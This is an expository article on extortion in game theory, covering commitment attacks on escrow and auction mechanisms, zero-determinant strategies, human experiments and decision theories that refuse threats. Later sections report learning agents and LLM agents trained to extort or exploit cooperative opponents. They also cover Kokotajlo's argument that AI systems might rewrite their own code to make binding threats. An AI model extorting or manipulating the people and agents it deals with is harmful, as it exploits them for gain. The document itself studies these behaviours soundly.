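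Lee now gets his worst outcome. If he could commit before the other two, he could protect Kim by committing to choose A if Jo carried out her threat. Kim would prefer A to D, so the threat would fail. Committing last doesn't help him, because by then he knows whether Jo will go left, and if she will, he prefers B to A. Kim can foresee this, so she gives in as before.

The theorem uses the same reasoning. If some players can change the result by committing, one more player who commits after them can't restore the original equilibrium. So a designer who has shown that commitments by all the players can't change a game's result doesn't need to check smaller groups.

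### Two escrow mechanisms

Landis and Schwartzbach applied their test to two programs that hold a buyer's money in escrow until the goods arrive. Both programs give the buyer and seller good reason to be honest when neither can commit.

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari designed the first for digital goods. Suppose a file costs 10 dollars and is worth 15 to the buyer, and each side puts down a deposit of 3 dollars. The seller publishes a fingerprint of the file, a short code computed from its contents, and then submits either the right file or a wrong one. The buyer accepts or disputes it. If he disputes it, the program compares the file with the fingerprint. He loses his deposit if the file was right. If it was wrong, he gets all his money back and the seller loses her deposit.

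| File submitted | Buyer's response | Buyer gets | Seller gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | accepts | 5 | 10 |
| right | disputes | 2 | 10 |
| wrong | accepts | −10 | 10 |
| wrong | disputes | 0 | −3 |

Without commitments, the seller submits the right file and the buyer accepts it. If both can commit and the seller goes first, she commits to submitting a wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. He gets 2 dollars if he obeys and 0 if he refuses, so he obeys and loses his deposit. In this simplified version, the attack works only if the deposit is smaller than the 5 dollars he gains from the trade. In the full version, either side can also submit garbage, and Landis and Schwartzbach say that the seller can then succeed whatever the size of the deposit.

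The seller gains nothing from this, because she gets 10 dollars whether or not he disputes. The result assumes that players are "weakly malicious", meaning they hurt others when they lose nothing by doing so. It therefore shows a weakness in the program, but not that anyone could profit from it. Still, a rival who wanted to hurt the buyer could give the seller a motive by paying her just a cent.

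The attack also requires that the buyer be able to commit. The seller has to submit the file before he responds, so she can make her choice depend on his commitment but not on what he does with the file.

Schwartzbach's own mechanism relies on an arbitrator who sometimes makes mistakes. The buyer pays into the program, the seller sends the goods privately, and the buyer either accepts the delivery or adds a deposit to dispute it. The seller can then give in, or add a deposit and go to arbitration. Suppose the price is 10 dollars, each deposit equals the price, and the arbitrator is wrong in one case out of ten. A buyer who loses in arbitration forfeits 20 dollars, which is the price plus the deposit.

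If the seller tried the same attack, obeying would leave the buyer with 15 − 0.9 × 20 = −3 dollars on average. If he refused, the worst she could do would be to send nothing and contest his complaint, which would cost him 0.1 × 20 = 2 dollars, so he would refuse. She also wouldn't want him to make a false complaint, because the risk of the arbitrator wrongly upholding it would cost her 2 dollars on average compared with a sale that he accepts. This gives her a reason to avoid disputes, which she lacked under the first mechanism. Landis and Schwartzbach found this mechanism fully resilient, but they have no general method for designing others like it.

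### Commitments between competitors

Threatening one group can also be a way to take money from another. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) examines this for currency exchanges on blockchains. Computers take turns adding a block of transactions to the ledger. Whoever controls the next block decides which trades to include and in what order, and can use this power to make traders pay more.

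They compare the block producers to vendors who sell popsicles along a one-way boardwalk. Suppose a customer values a popsicle at 1 dollar, but loses 5% of what a purchase is worth to her for each vendor she passes. Making a popsicle costs nothing. Without commitments, competition drives the second vendor's price to zero. The customer can get 95 cents of value by walking on, so the first vendor can't charge more than 5 cents.

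If everyone can commit and the first vendor does so before anyone else, he can take the whole dollar. He commits to giving his popsicles away unless every other vendor commits to charging a dollar. A vendor who refused would sell nothing, so the others lose nothing by obeying. Once they have raised their prices, the customer has no better offer, and the first vendor can demand that she commit to paying him a dollar. She and the other vendors are indifferent between obeying and refusing, but he could offer each of them a small payment to obey. He threatens the other vendors with a price cut, which the customer would welcome.

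Landis and Schwartzbach believe nobody can carry out this attack yet, partly because most blockchains limit what their programs can do. They warn that block producers would have a strong incentive to use it if it became possible.

Commitments can also help bidders cheat an auctioneer, as Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) show in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*. Suppose two identical items are for sale, and three bidders value an item at 6, 8 and 10 dollars and know one another's values. The two highest bidders would normally each pay just over 6 dollars. But the bidder with the highest value can commit to offering two cents if the others commit to offering one cent, and to bidding as usual if they don't. If they do, she gets an item for almost nothing, and the others each have an even chance of getting the second. The 8-dollar bidder then expects to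 gain about 4 dollars instead of 2, and the 6-dollar bidder about 3 instead of nothing. The auctioneer loses nearly 12 dollars. No bidder has extorted another, since the only threat was to bid normally.

In other games, commitments help everyone. Ullmann-Margalit's two soldiers would both flee without commitments, but both will stay if one can commit to staying on the condition that the other commits to staying too. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) describes how smart contracts can turn Pareto-optimal outcomes of this kind into equilibria when they otherwise wouldn't be. Because commitments change its equilibrium, the soldiers' game isn't Stackelberg resilient. A game fails that test even if the change is an improvement, so a designer who insists on resilience may rule out useful agreements along with extortion.

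### Extortion by promised rewards

Stackelberg resilience assumes that the payoffs stay the same and that only the players can commit. An outsider who can promise people money may change the result of a fully resilient game. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) describes how someone can use such a promise to extort a fee.

In one of their examples, two players, here called Mia and Noah, choose at the same time. Mia's payoff comes first.

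| | Noah plays left | Noah plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Mia plays top | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| Mia plays bottom | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

Mia does better by playing bottom and Noah by playing right, whatever the other does, and these choices give both their favourite outcome. An outsider tells Mia to pay him 2 dollars, and commits to paying Noah 3 dollars for playing left if she refuses. If she refused, Noah would get 11 from left and 10 from right, so he would play left and Mia would get 6. Paying the outsider leaves her with 8, so she pays. The outsider earns 2 dollars without giving Noah anything. He has to bind himself in advance, because he would have no reason to pay Noah once Mia had refused.

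The scheme requires that everyone can predict what will happen with and without the promise, so Ramírez and colleagues consider games with a single equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. Let M and N be Mia's and Noah's payoffs before any transfers. Let (*b*, *r*) be the original equilibrium, *l* the action that the outsider would pay for, and *m* Mia's best response to *l*. For two players with two actions each, the promised payment *p* must satisfy

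*p* > N(*b*, *r*) − N(*b*, *l*) and *p* > N(*m*, *r*) − N(*m*, *l*).

The first condition makes Noah want to leave the original equilibrium. The second keeps him at *l* after Mia has adjusted to his choice. She will pay a fee *f* if

*f* < M(*b*, *r*) − M(*m*, *l*).

In the example, Mia plays bottom in both cases. The promise must therefore exceed 10 − 8 = 2 dollars, and the fee must stay below 10 − 6 = 4 dollars.

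These formulas leave out one possible reply: Mia could refuse the demand and promise Noah just over 1 dollar for playing right, which would again make right worth more to him than left. She would keep almost 9 dollars instead of 8. In general, outbidding a promise of *p* costs her slightly more than *p* − 2 dollars. If she can reply this way, the outsider has to promise 6 dollars before he can charge a fee close to 4. This is a small obstacle if he expects never to pay, but he needs enough money to make the promise binding.

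Ramírez and colleagues find that 56.25% of two-player games with two actions each are open to this kind of extortion, counting games by how the players rank the outcomes. A game is vulnerable if at least one player gets its favourite outcome in equilibrium, because that player has something to lose. Games like Mia and Noah's, where both players get their favourite outcome, are the most exposed, since the outsider can choose either as his victim. These are also the games where no calculation is needed to show that they pass the test for Stackelberg resilience.

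The outsider can also threaten to reward the victim herself. Suppose Noah's payoffs when Mia plays top are 6 from left and 4 from right, and everything else stays the same. The outsider demands 2 dollars from Mia and commits to paying her 3 dollars for playing top if she refuses. She would then prefer top whatever Noah did. Noah would expect this and play left, so she would get 4 + 3 = 7 dollars. She is better off paying the fee, which leaves her with 8. The promise would not harm her if she could first commit to playing bottom or to turning down the reward. About one in six of these small games is vulnerable to this version of the threat.

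The predictions assume that the players reason correctly about what the others will do. An earlier paper, *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023), simulated players who learn by trial and error. Depending on the game, these players did not always reach the predicted equilibrium, and an outsider could end up worse off than if he had made no offer.

### Bans that cover only punishment

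A law against punishing people who refuse a demand would not stop the outsider, who only offers to pay people. He could change Noah's choice in the same way by fining him 3 dollars for playing right. If the law banned the fine but allowed the reward, he would use the reward, and Mia would face the same loss.

A definition based on the victim's baseline does cover the scheme. Without the demand, Mia would get 10 and the outsider nothing. If he carries out his threat, she gets 6 and he loses 3. If she gives in, she gets 8 and he gains 2. All five of Armstrong's conditions for extortion hold, although nobody in the story is punished. Threat-resistance does not cover the promise, because the reward depends on Noah's choice.

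Forbidding all conditional payments would also forbid wages and prizes. A narrower law might forbid charging a fee to withdraw a promise to pay someone. But Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues point out that governments sometimes make offers of this form. A government might tell a car maker to pay a tax on petrol cars or accept a subsidy for building electric ones. To distinguish such an offer from extortion, a court would need to consider the purpose of the payment or what the car maker was entitled to expect.

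Their paper also contains a game in which one player demands 3 dollars from the other and promises that, if he refuses, she will pay him 2 dollars to take a certain action. She gets 10 if she makes no offer, 13 if he pays, and 12 if he refuses and takes the reward. Armstrong's conditions don't count her demand as extortion, because she would gain from paying him even if he had no option to pay her.

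Promised payments can do harm even when nobody intends extortion. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) studies an adviser and a decision-maker who can promise payments that depend on the decision and on facts revealed later. The ability to make these promises can eliminate an efficient equilibrium of the original game, even if both players know all the relevant facts and contracts cost nothing.

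Binding promises to strangers already exist. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) reports on working contracts that pay participants in the Ethereum blockchain to act against its rules or interests. A designer who can't prevent such offers may still be able to make them expensive. In *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains*, Mouallem and Eyal (2026) consider an attacker who bribes a group of people not to report an event they are supposed to report. The total cost of the bribes grows in proportion to the group's size in a simple design, but with the square of its size in theirs, so a group ten times as large costs about a hundred times as much to bribe. An extorter who only threatens to pay bribes keeps his money if the victim gives in, but he has to put up more of it to make the threat binding, and he loses more if the victim refuses.

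## Extortion in repeated games

People who deal with each other repeatedly can make threats without announcing them, because each can respond to what the other did earlier. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that one player can use such responses to claim a fixed, unequal share of the gains from cooperation. They called this extortion, which gave the word a second technical meaning.

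They studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version used here, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. As with Ullmann-Margalit's soldiers, each player does better in a single round by defecting, whatever the other does.

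### How one player fixes the ratio

A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Suppose Olga uses the probabilities 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0 against Paul. In the table, a player's gain is their payoff minus 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

| Last round | Olga's gain | Paul's gain | Olga's gain − 3 × Paul's | Chance that Olga cooperates next | Change in that chance |
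|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| only Olga cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| only Paul cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts Olga's chance of cooperating in the last round as 1 if she did cooperate and 0 if she didn't. Each entry is 1/26 of the number two columns to its left. Over a long game, the changes must average out to zero, since a probability can't keep rising or falling. Olga's gain minus three times Paul's must therefore also average zero:

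Olga's average payoff − 1 = 3 × (Paul's average payoff − 1).

This argument makes no assumption about how Paul plays. It follows a short proof in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012). Theorists use the term "zero-determinant strategies" for strategies that enforce a linear relation between the payoffs, because Press and Dyson's own proof makes a determinant equal to zero.

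To claim χ times the other player's gain instead of three times, Olga would set the change after each outcome to

φ × [(her payoff − 1) − χ × (his payoff − 1)],

where φ is a positive number no larger than 1/(4χ + 1), which keeps all four probabilities between 0 and 1. In the table, χ is 3 and φ is 1/26. Setting χ to 1 and φ to 1/5 gives tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move, which keeps the two payoffs equal.

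If Paul always cooperates, Olga cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. He then averages about 1.91 and she averages about 3.73, which is more than she would get from mutual cooperation. If he always defects, she soon stops cooperating for good, and both get 1. Paul's best reply is to cooperate every time, although each point he gains brings her three. Olga could demand a larger share by raising χ, but her payoff would never exceed 13/3, and Paul's would approach 1, leaving him almost no reason to cooperate.

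Press and Dyson simulated a victim who kept making small changes that raised his own score. With χ set to 5, he ended up cooperating fully in every run and scored about 1.59 to the extorter's 3.94. They had no general proof that such a learner ends up cooperating fully.

Olga never states a demand, and whether her strategy counts as extortion in the earlier sense depends on the baseline. If the baseline is mutual defection, Paul gains 0.91 a round by giving in, so Olga is only driving a hard bargain. If it is mutual cooperation, he loses 1.09 a round, and Armstrong's conditions all hold. Press and Dyson compared the situation to the ultimatum game. Paul might refuse to cooperate in the hope that Olga will reduce χ, but that works only if she is watching and can still change her strategy.

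### Horizon and memory

Olga needs a long game, but not an infinite one. Her chance of cooperating can't change by more than 1 between the start and end of the game, so after *N* rounds her average gain differs from three times Paul's by at most 26/*N*. After 100 rounds, the difference is at most about a quarter of a point.

Paul also needs a reason to care about later rounds. Suppose Olga defects in the first round, and the game has a fixed chance of ending after each round. If that chance is above 5/18 (about 28%), Paul earns more by always defecting than by always cooperating. If both know which round is the last and neither can commit, reasoning backward from that round leads them to defect in every round. Press and Dyson's theory avoids these problems by giving late rounds the same weight as early ones, and *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*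 (2026) develops it further for that case.

Paul can't change the ratio by remembering more rounds. Press and Dyson proved that against an opponent who looks back only one round, any strategy with a longer memory produces the same average result as some memory-one strategy.

Paul can still make sure that Olga gains nothing by playing tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat keeps their payoffs equal, while Olga's strategy makes her gain three times his, so neither can gain anything and each gets 1. Young (2017), in *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that tit-for-tat is also an efficient defence when the players take turns to move. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a computer search that found strategies with a three-round memory that cooperate with players using the same strategy and never fall behind an opponent. These strategies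 hold Olga to 1 for the same reason. But any of these defences makes Paul give up 0.91 a round against her, so refusal is worthwhile only if it changes her behaviour or brings him better results with other people.

### Who meets whom

If successful strategies spread by imitation, extorters increasingly meet other extorters. When both players use Olga's strategy, each player's gain must be three times the other's, so both gains are zero and each player gets 1, while two cooperators would get 3 each.

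Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations in which players tend to copy those who earn more and occasionally try new strategies. They mostly used the donation game, a simpler prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff but raises the other player's by more. In a population of defectors, an extorter earns as much as everyone else, so extortion can spread by chance. Players who start to cooperate then do better than those who don't. Once defectors are rare, another strategy, win-stay-lose-shift, takes over. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round, and it outperforms extorters directly if the population is larger than 1 + χ. Extortion can therefore help a population move away from mutual defection, but it doesn't last.

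Extortion lasted in populations of up to about ten players. In a group that small, a player can noticeably improve her relative position by reducing a rival's payoff, even if she earns little herself.

*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) found that larger populations move towards generous strategies, which are also zero-determinant. A generous player takes the larger share of any loss relative to the payoff for mutual cooperation. For example, a generous Olga could always cooperate unless Paul had defected in the last round. If he had, she would cooperate with probability 2/11 if she had cooperated in that round, and 4/11 if she had defected too. Her average payoff would fall short of 3 by three times as much as his. But if both players used this strategy, they would get 3 each.

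Stewart and Plotkin simulated a thousand populations of 100 players, all starting from extortion, and on average they evolved to generosity. When players could adopt any memory-one strategy, populations spent over 100 times as long near the most durable generous strategies as chance would predict. Too much generosity is risky, however. If payoffs have only a weak influence on whom people copy, a generous strategy in a population of *N* is safe from replacement only if the other player bears at least

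(*N* + 1) / (2*N* − 1)

times the generous player's loss. In large populations this is about half, so the generous Olga, whose opponent bears only a third as much as she does, would be too generous to last. The result holds against newcomers with any length of memory.

Extorters do much better if they never meet one another. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund also simulated two separate populations, such as host animals and the microbes inside them. When both adapted at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the microbes adapted much faster, they learned to cooperate no matter what the hosts did, and the hosts slowly learned to extort them. In one simulation, the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus on average. Adapting slowly helps the extorter because one who adapted quickly would start defecting against her fully cooperative victims, who would then stop cooperating.

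Extortion is also harder in larger groups. In a public goods game, players pay into a common fund that grows and is then shared equally. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* shows that an upper limit on the extortion factor becomes more likely as the number of players rises.

### Experiments with people

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested whether people give in to extortion as the theory predicts. Sixty students from a first-year biology course at two German universities each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without knowing how long the game would last or whether the opponent was a person. The students would have earned the most by cooperating in every round, whichever program they faced. If they had done so, the extorting programs would have earned more than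 the generous ones.

| Program | Relation it enforced | Students | Program's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong extortion | its gain over mutual defection is 3 times the student's | 16 | 19.2 cents |
| mild extortion | its gain is 1.5 times the student's | 14 | 20.8 cents |
| mild generosity | its loss from mutual cooperation is 1.5 times the student's | 14 | 23.5 cents |
| strong generosity | its loss is 3 times the student's | 16 | 23.7 cents |

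The extorting programs earned more than the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extorting ones. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extorting programs and 67.7% against generous ones. Their cooperation with generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With extorting programs, it rose only from 30.3% to 39.7%, which could have been chance. A third of the students facing extorting programs never cooperated in the last ten rounds, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous programs.

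Both sides lost money when students refused to cooperate. Against strong extortion, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Students facing strong extortion earned an average of €7.65 from the game, while those facing strong generosity earned €16.78.

More than half the students said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. Some of the difference may have a simpler cause, because students generally copied the program's previous move. They cooperated in 81.1% of rounds after the program had cooperated and in 22.0% after it had defected. The generous programs opened with cooperation and the extorting ones with defection, so the students had reason to respond differently before they could have detected an unfair ratio.

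The students may also have had too little time to learn that cooperating was in their interest. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) suggests this may be why its own experiment gave the opposite result. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had considered this explanation but objected that students learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were equally complicated.

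People also try to extort each other. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion succeeded only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, attempts to extort made cooperation break down. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved like extorters earned more from the game than their partners but less than generous players did. Their total earnings were higher than the generous players' only because the experimenters paid a €10 bonus for being competitive. The extorters didn't become more cooperative when their partners resisted.

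Players with power over their partners can profit from extortion even without a bonus. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* gave one player in each group the power to have a partner replaced. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 behaved like extorters. The extorters averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1 cents, while the players who had this power but didn't extort averaged 22.1 cents. A partner who resists extortion may be replaced, so he can't punish the extorter as the students did.

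### Learning agents

Many learning programs resemble the victim Press and Dyson described. These naive learners adjust their strategies to raise their own scores and treat their opponents as a fixed part of the environment. In opponent shaping, researchers train a second agent to exploit how a naive learner adjusts its strategy.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, rewarded an agent for its total score over 100 strategy updates by a naive learner. They describe their method as the first to learn zero-determinant extortion. In their game, each player scored −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected, while a lone defector scored 0 and its victim −3. The agent averaged −0.51. The naive learner averaged −2.14, slightly worse than if both had always defected.

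*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the result surprised the researchers. They had not programmed the agent to extort, but they had trained it to profit from a naive learner, and extortion is a good way to do that. Other training methods led to similar behaviour. In *Meta-Value Learning* (2023), an agent adopted an extortion strategy at once and then adjusted it to exploit the learner further. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) found extortion-like behaviour in long games with a fixed end and in a game where two players collect coins on a grid.

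Two shaping agents often end up cooperating. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, linked this to the agents' ability to influence each other's learning. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested the explanation in stages, using agents that can adapt to an opponent within a single 100-round game.

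They first trained an agent against a wide variety of fixed strategies, and it learned to identify which one it was facing and respond optimally. They then stopped training this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both moved towards cooperation as training continued. Two players with Olga's fixed strategy would have stayed at mutual defection, but these agents could still adapt.

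The result depended on whom the agents met in training. Agents that played half their games against random fixed strategies and half against other learners learned to cooperate. They learned to defect if they trained only against another learner, or if the researchers told them which opponent they faced. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* reports that learning can also lead to a reciprocal strategy with a two-round memory, which did well against many opponents and increased cooperation in simulated populations.

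Language models can learn to exploit each other in the same way. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of a small open model, gemma-2-2b-it, to play the prisoner's dilemma. When both were naive learners, they ended up defecting and got 1 each. When one trained as a shaper, it averaged 3.96, close to the game's apparent maximum of about 4, while the other averaged only 0.10. The other model would have done better by always defecting, whereas Olga's victim has good reason to cooperate. The shaper cooperated often at first, then reduced its cooperation in stages while the other model kept cooperating.

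Larger models show some tendency to exploit others without such training. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments where the chance of the game ending varied. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative and did very badly against hostile opponents. Taking advantage of a cooperator is easier than enforcing a fixed ratio, so these results don't establish that any model used extortion in Press and Dyson's sense.

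Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, which chose its moves from a fixed set of single words. They left open whether larger models are better at shaping or harder to exploit, and how the results would change if the models could negotiate before they moved.

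## Refusing unfair demands

A victim with no arbitrator and no way to redesign the game can still refuse to pay. Suppose Alice has the button from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, which would cost Bob 10,000 dollars and her 500 if she pressed it, and she demands 1,000 dollars from him. Once she has bound herself to press it unless he pays, Bob saves 9,000 dollars by paying. But if she had known beforehand that he would refuse, she would have expected to lose 500 dollars and gain nothing, so she would have had no reason to threaten him.

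### What a policy of refusal needs

The policy works only if Alice predicts it. Suppose she thinks that Bob will pay with probability *p*, and that she will have to press the button if he doesn't. On average, the threat brings her

1000*p* − 500(1 − *p*),

which is above zero if *p* is more than 1/3. Bob therefore doesn't need a reputation for never paying, as long as she thinks he refuses at least two times in three. In general, a demand for *D* dollars that costs *C* dollars to enforce is worth making if the victim pays with a probability above *C*/(*C* + *D*), so cheap threats are the hardest to discourage. If Alice can back down without loss, any chance of payment makes it worth her while to ask.

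Bob also has to bear the cost when the prediction fails. Some people will threaten him because they haven't heard of his policy or don't believe it. If a policy of paying would bring him exactly one demand, it would cost him 1,000 dollars. A policy of refusing costs him 10,000 dollars times the chance that somebody threatens him anyway, so it is cheaper only if that chance is below one in ten. (Surrogate goals, which divert threats to a harmless target, would reduce this loss.)

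Refusal is even harder when the victim can't see exactly what the other side is taking. Wolitzky (2023), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, gives the example of a country that builds on disputed islands while its rival can't tell whether the buildings are military. In his model, a claimant takes a share of a surplus, and the responder sees only a rough indication of how much before accepting or fighting. If they meet only once and the responder ever accepts, the claimant claims the whole surplus. The responder must still refuse sometimes, because the claimant would claim even more if every claim were accepted.

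If the claimant and the responder meet repeatedly, he can hold her to a smaller share by fighting whenever the evidence crosses a fixed threshold. Accepting is worth more to him than fighting, so he will be tempted to accept even when the threshold is crossed. To counter this, the strategy includes a risk of permanent conflict if he does. This works if the claimant sees the same evidence. If only the responder sees it, she can't tell when he should have fought, and Wolitzky shows that a large class of strategies then fails to deter her from claiming everything.

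### Decision theories that refuse

Causal decision theory, the standard academic account of rational choice, recommends whichever act has the best effects from now on, so it recommends that Bob pay once Alice has committed herself. Logical decision theory, a family that includes updateless and functional decision theory, recommends the policy that does best when other people may have predicted it before they acted. An updateless agent keeps reasoning this way even after a threat arrives, and it refuses because people have less reason to threaten someone who predictably refuses. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* presents this as a reputation for rationality, where economists might see a reputation for useful irrationality.

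The same reasoning can also support greedy demands. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, considers an ultimatum game over 10 dollars, with offers in whole dollars. A causal responder accepts 1 dollar. An updateless responder facing a causal proposer who can predict him does best by rejecting any offer below 9 dollars, and the proposer then offers 9.

If both players are updateless, each wants the other to treat its policy as fixed. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who helped develop these theories, wrote that nobody had derived a formal solution to this case. The advice never to give in is therefore not a theorem of logical decision theory, at least when both sides follow that theory. In Chicken, if each driver regards the other's refusal to swerve as a threat and goes straight on principle, they crash.

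Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this danger could push agents into committing too early. He considers agents who choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such agents threaten anyone likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation matters enough. Each therefore wants the others to learn of its commitment before they make their own. The outcome depends on the order in which they learn about each other, which may differ from the order in time.

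In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then commit to punishing bullies. One counts any demand for more than the Nash solution gives as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet years later and go to war, although each only wanted to protect itself. Carol and Dan could have a similar conflict over their two plans, since the Nash solution favours Dan and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution favours Carol. If each has committed to refusing anything less than the solution that favours them, they both get nothing.

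Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents might make bad commitments even if they saw this coming. They would all gain from thinking longer, but each has a reason to commit before the others do, when it knows less. He gives two reasons why AI systems might fight costly battles of this kind even if people rarely do. An AI system could bind itself more firmly than a person by changing its own code, and it might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He was not certain that the problem would be a big one.

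### Accepting some unfair offers

Agents who disagree about fairness can avoid losing everything if they refuse only as much as they need to. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed that an agent should accept less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than its own fair share. Suppose one player thinks a fair result is 12 points each, and the other thinks it is 11 for the first player and 13 for herself. Without a deal, each gets 8. If the first player accepted 11 and 13, he would reward the second for her view of fairness. He can safely accept 10 for himself and 11 for her, because she would get less than the 12 he considers fair. By the same principle, a victim should not pay an extortionist, because the payment would leave the extortionist better off than if he had left the victim alone.

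In Yudkowsky's later version, an agent sometimes accepts an unfair offer, but not often enough for the other side to gain by making it. Suppose Alice proposes how to divide 100 dollars, and Bob thinks 50 each is fair. She offers him 40 and would keep 60. If he accepts with a probability just under 5/6, she expects just under 50 dollars, so she would do better to offer him 50. Bob expects about 33 dollars from the unfair offer, whereas both would get nothing if he always refused such offers.

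For any offer *q* below 50, Yudkowsky's suggested formula for the probability of accepting, scaled up to 100 dollars, is

(50 / (100 − *q*))^1.01.

With an exponent of exactly 1, Alice's expected payoff would be 50 dollars whatever she offered. The extra 0.01 makes it fall slightly as her offer becomes less fair. The last column of the table shows how often people accepted the same shares of 10 dollars in a study that Yudkowsky cites.

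| Offer to Bob | Bob accepts | Alice expects | Bob expects | People who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 96% |
| 40 | 83% | 49.9 | 33.3 | 79% |
| 30 | 71% | 49.8 | 21.4 | 45% |
| 20 | 62% | 49.8 | 12.4 | 27% |
| 10 | 55% | 49.7 | 5.5 | 20% |

People rejected offers of 30 or less much more often than the formula prescribes. They were also far more likely to accept 2 dollars out of 10 if they knew the proposer wasn't allowed to offer more. This suggests they were responding to the proposer's choice as well as the unequal result.

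A proposer can protect herself in the same way. If Bob refuses anything below 90 dollars, Alice can offer 90 with at most 55% probability and otherwise make an offer he will reject. His expected payoff is then at most 49.50 dollars, so he does better by accepting an equal split.

In a reply to the 2013 post, Armstrong suggested wasting less by giving each party the amount that the other thinks is fair for it. If Alice thinks 60 dollars for herself and 40 for Bob is fair, and Bob thinks an even split is fair, she gets 50, he gets 40, and they destroy the other 10. Both do better than under Yudkowsky's formula, but they need a way to destroy exactly 10 dollars, and in the ultimatum game Bob can only reject the whole deal. A commenter raised the more general objection that Alice gets 50 dollars however little she thinks Bob deserves, so slight spite, or even a mistake, could cost him a lot.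 Under Yudkowsky's formula, she at least loses a little by being unfair.

That small loss deters her only if she knows how Bob will respond. If she doesn't, a few generous responders can make low offers profitable. In Yudkowsky's example, responders accept an offer of 30 dollars with 70% probability, so the proposer expects 49 dollars. If more than 1 in 14 people instead accept with 90% probability, which is worth 63 dollars to the proposer, she does better by offering everyone 30. If the stricter responders always refused offers of 30, almost four in five people would have to be generous for a low offer to be profitable. Outright refusal costs Bob more each time, but it protects him better from people hoping to find an easy target.

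The method also takes each party's idea of fairness as given, and Yudkowsky did not derive the rule from more basic principles. Alice and Bob still lose almost 17 dollars on average if they honestly disagree about whether Bob should get 40 or 50 dollars. Bob also needs to know how much Alice gains from a deal, and she may lie about it. Yudkowsky accepted some waste because Armstrong had proved that no bargaining solution can always be Pareto-optimal and also remove every incentive to lie about utilities.

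Bob could also use graded refusal against the button threat by paying Alice with a probability just under 1/3, which would make the threat slightly unprofitable for her. If she threatened him anyway, he would lose about 7,000 dollars on average instead of the 10,000 he would lose by always refusing. But this probability depends on the 500 dollars it costs her to press the button. If it cost her only 5 dollars, he could safely pay only about one time in 200. When he doesn't know the cost, always refusing is safer.

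### Outcomes that nobody considers exploitative

The forum post *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns the idea of refusing exploitation into a general bargaining procedure. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited, though it may be happy to exploit others. The players choose an outcome that is in every player's fair set, such that no other outcome in all of those sets would make one player better off without making another worse off.

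The fair sets might not overlap, so the post places conditions on them. Whatever the others do, each player must have some response that doesn't leave it feeling exploited. Any mixture of two such responses must also be acceptable, and the acceptable responses can't change abruptly when the others change their behaviour slightly. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Nash used to prove that equilibria exist, then guarantees that at least one outcome lies in everyone's fair set.

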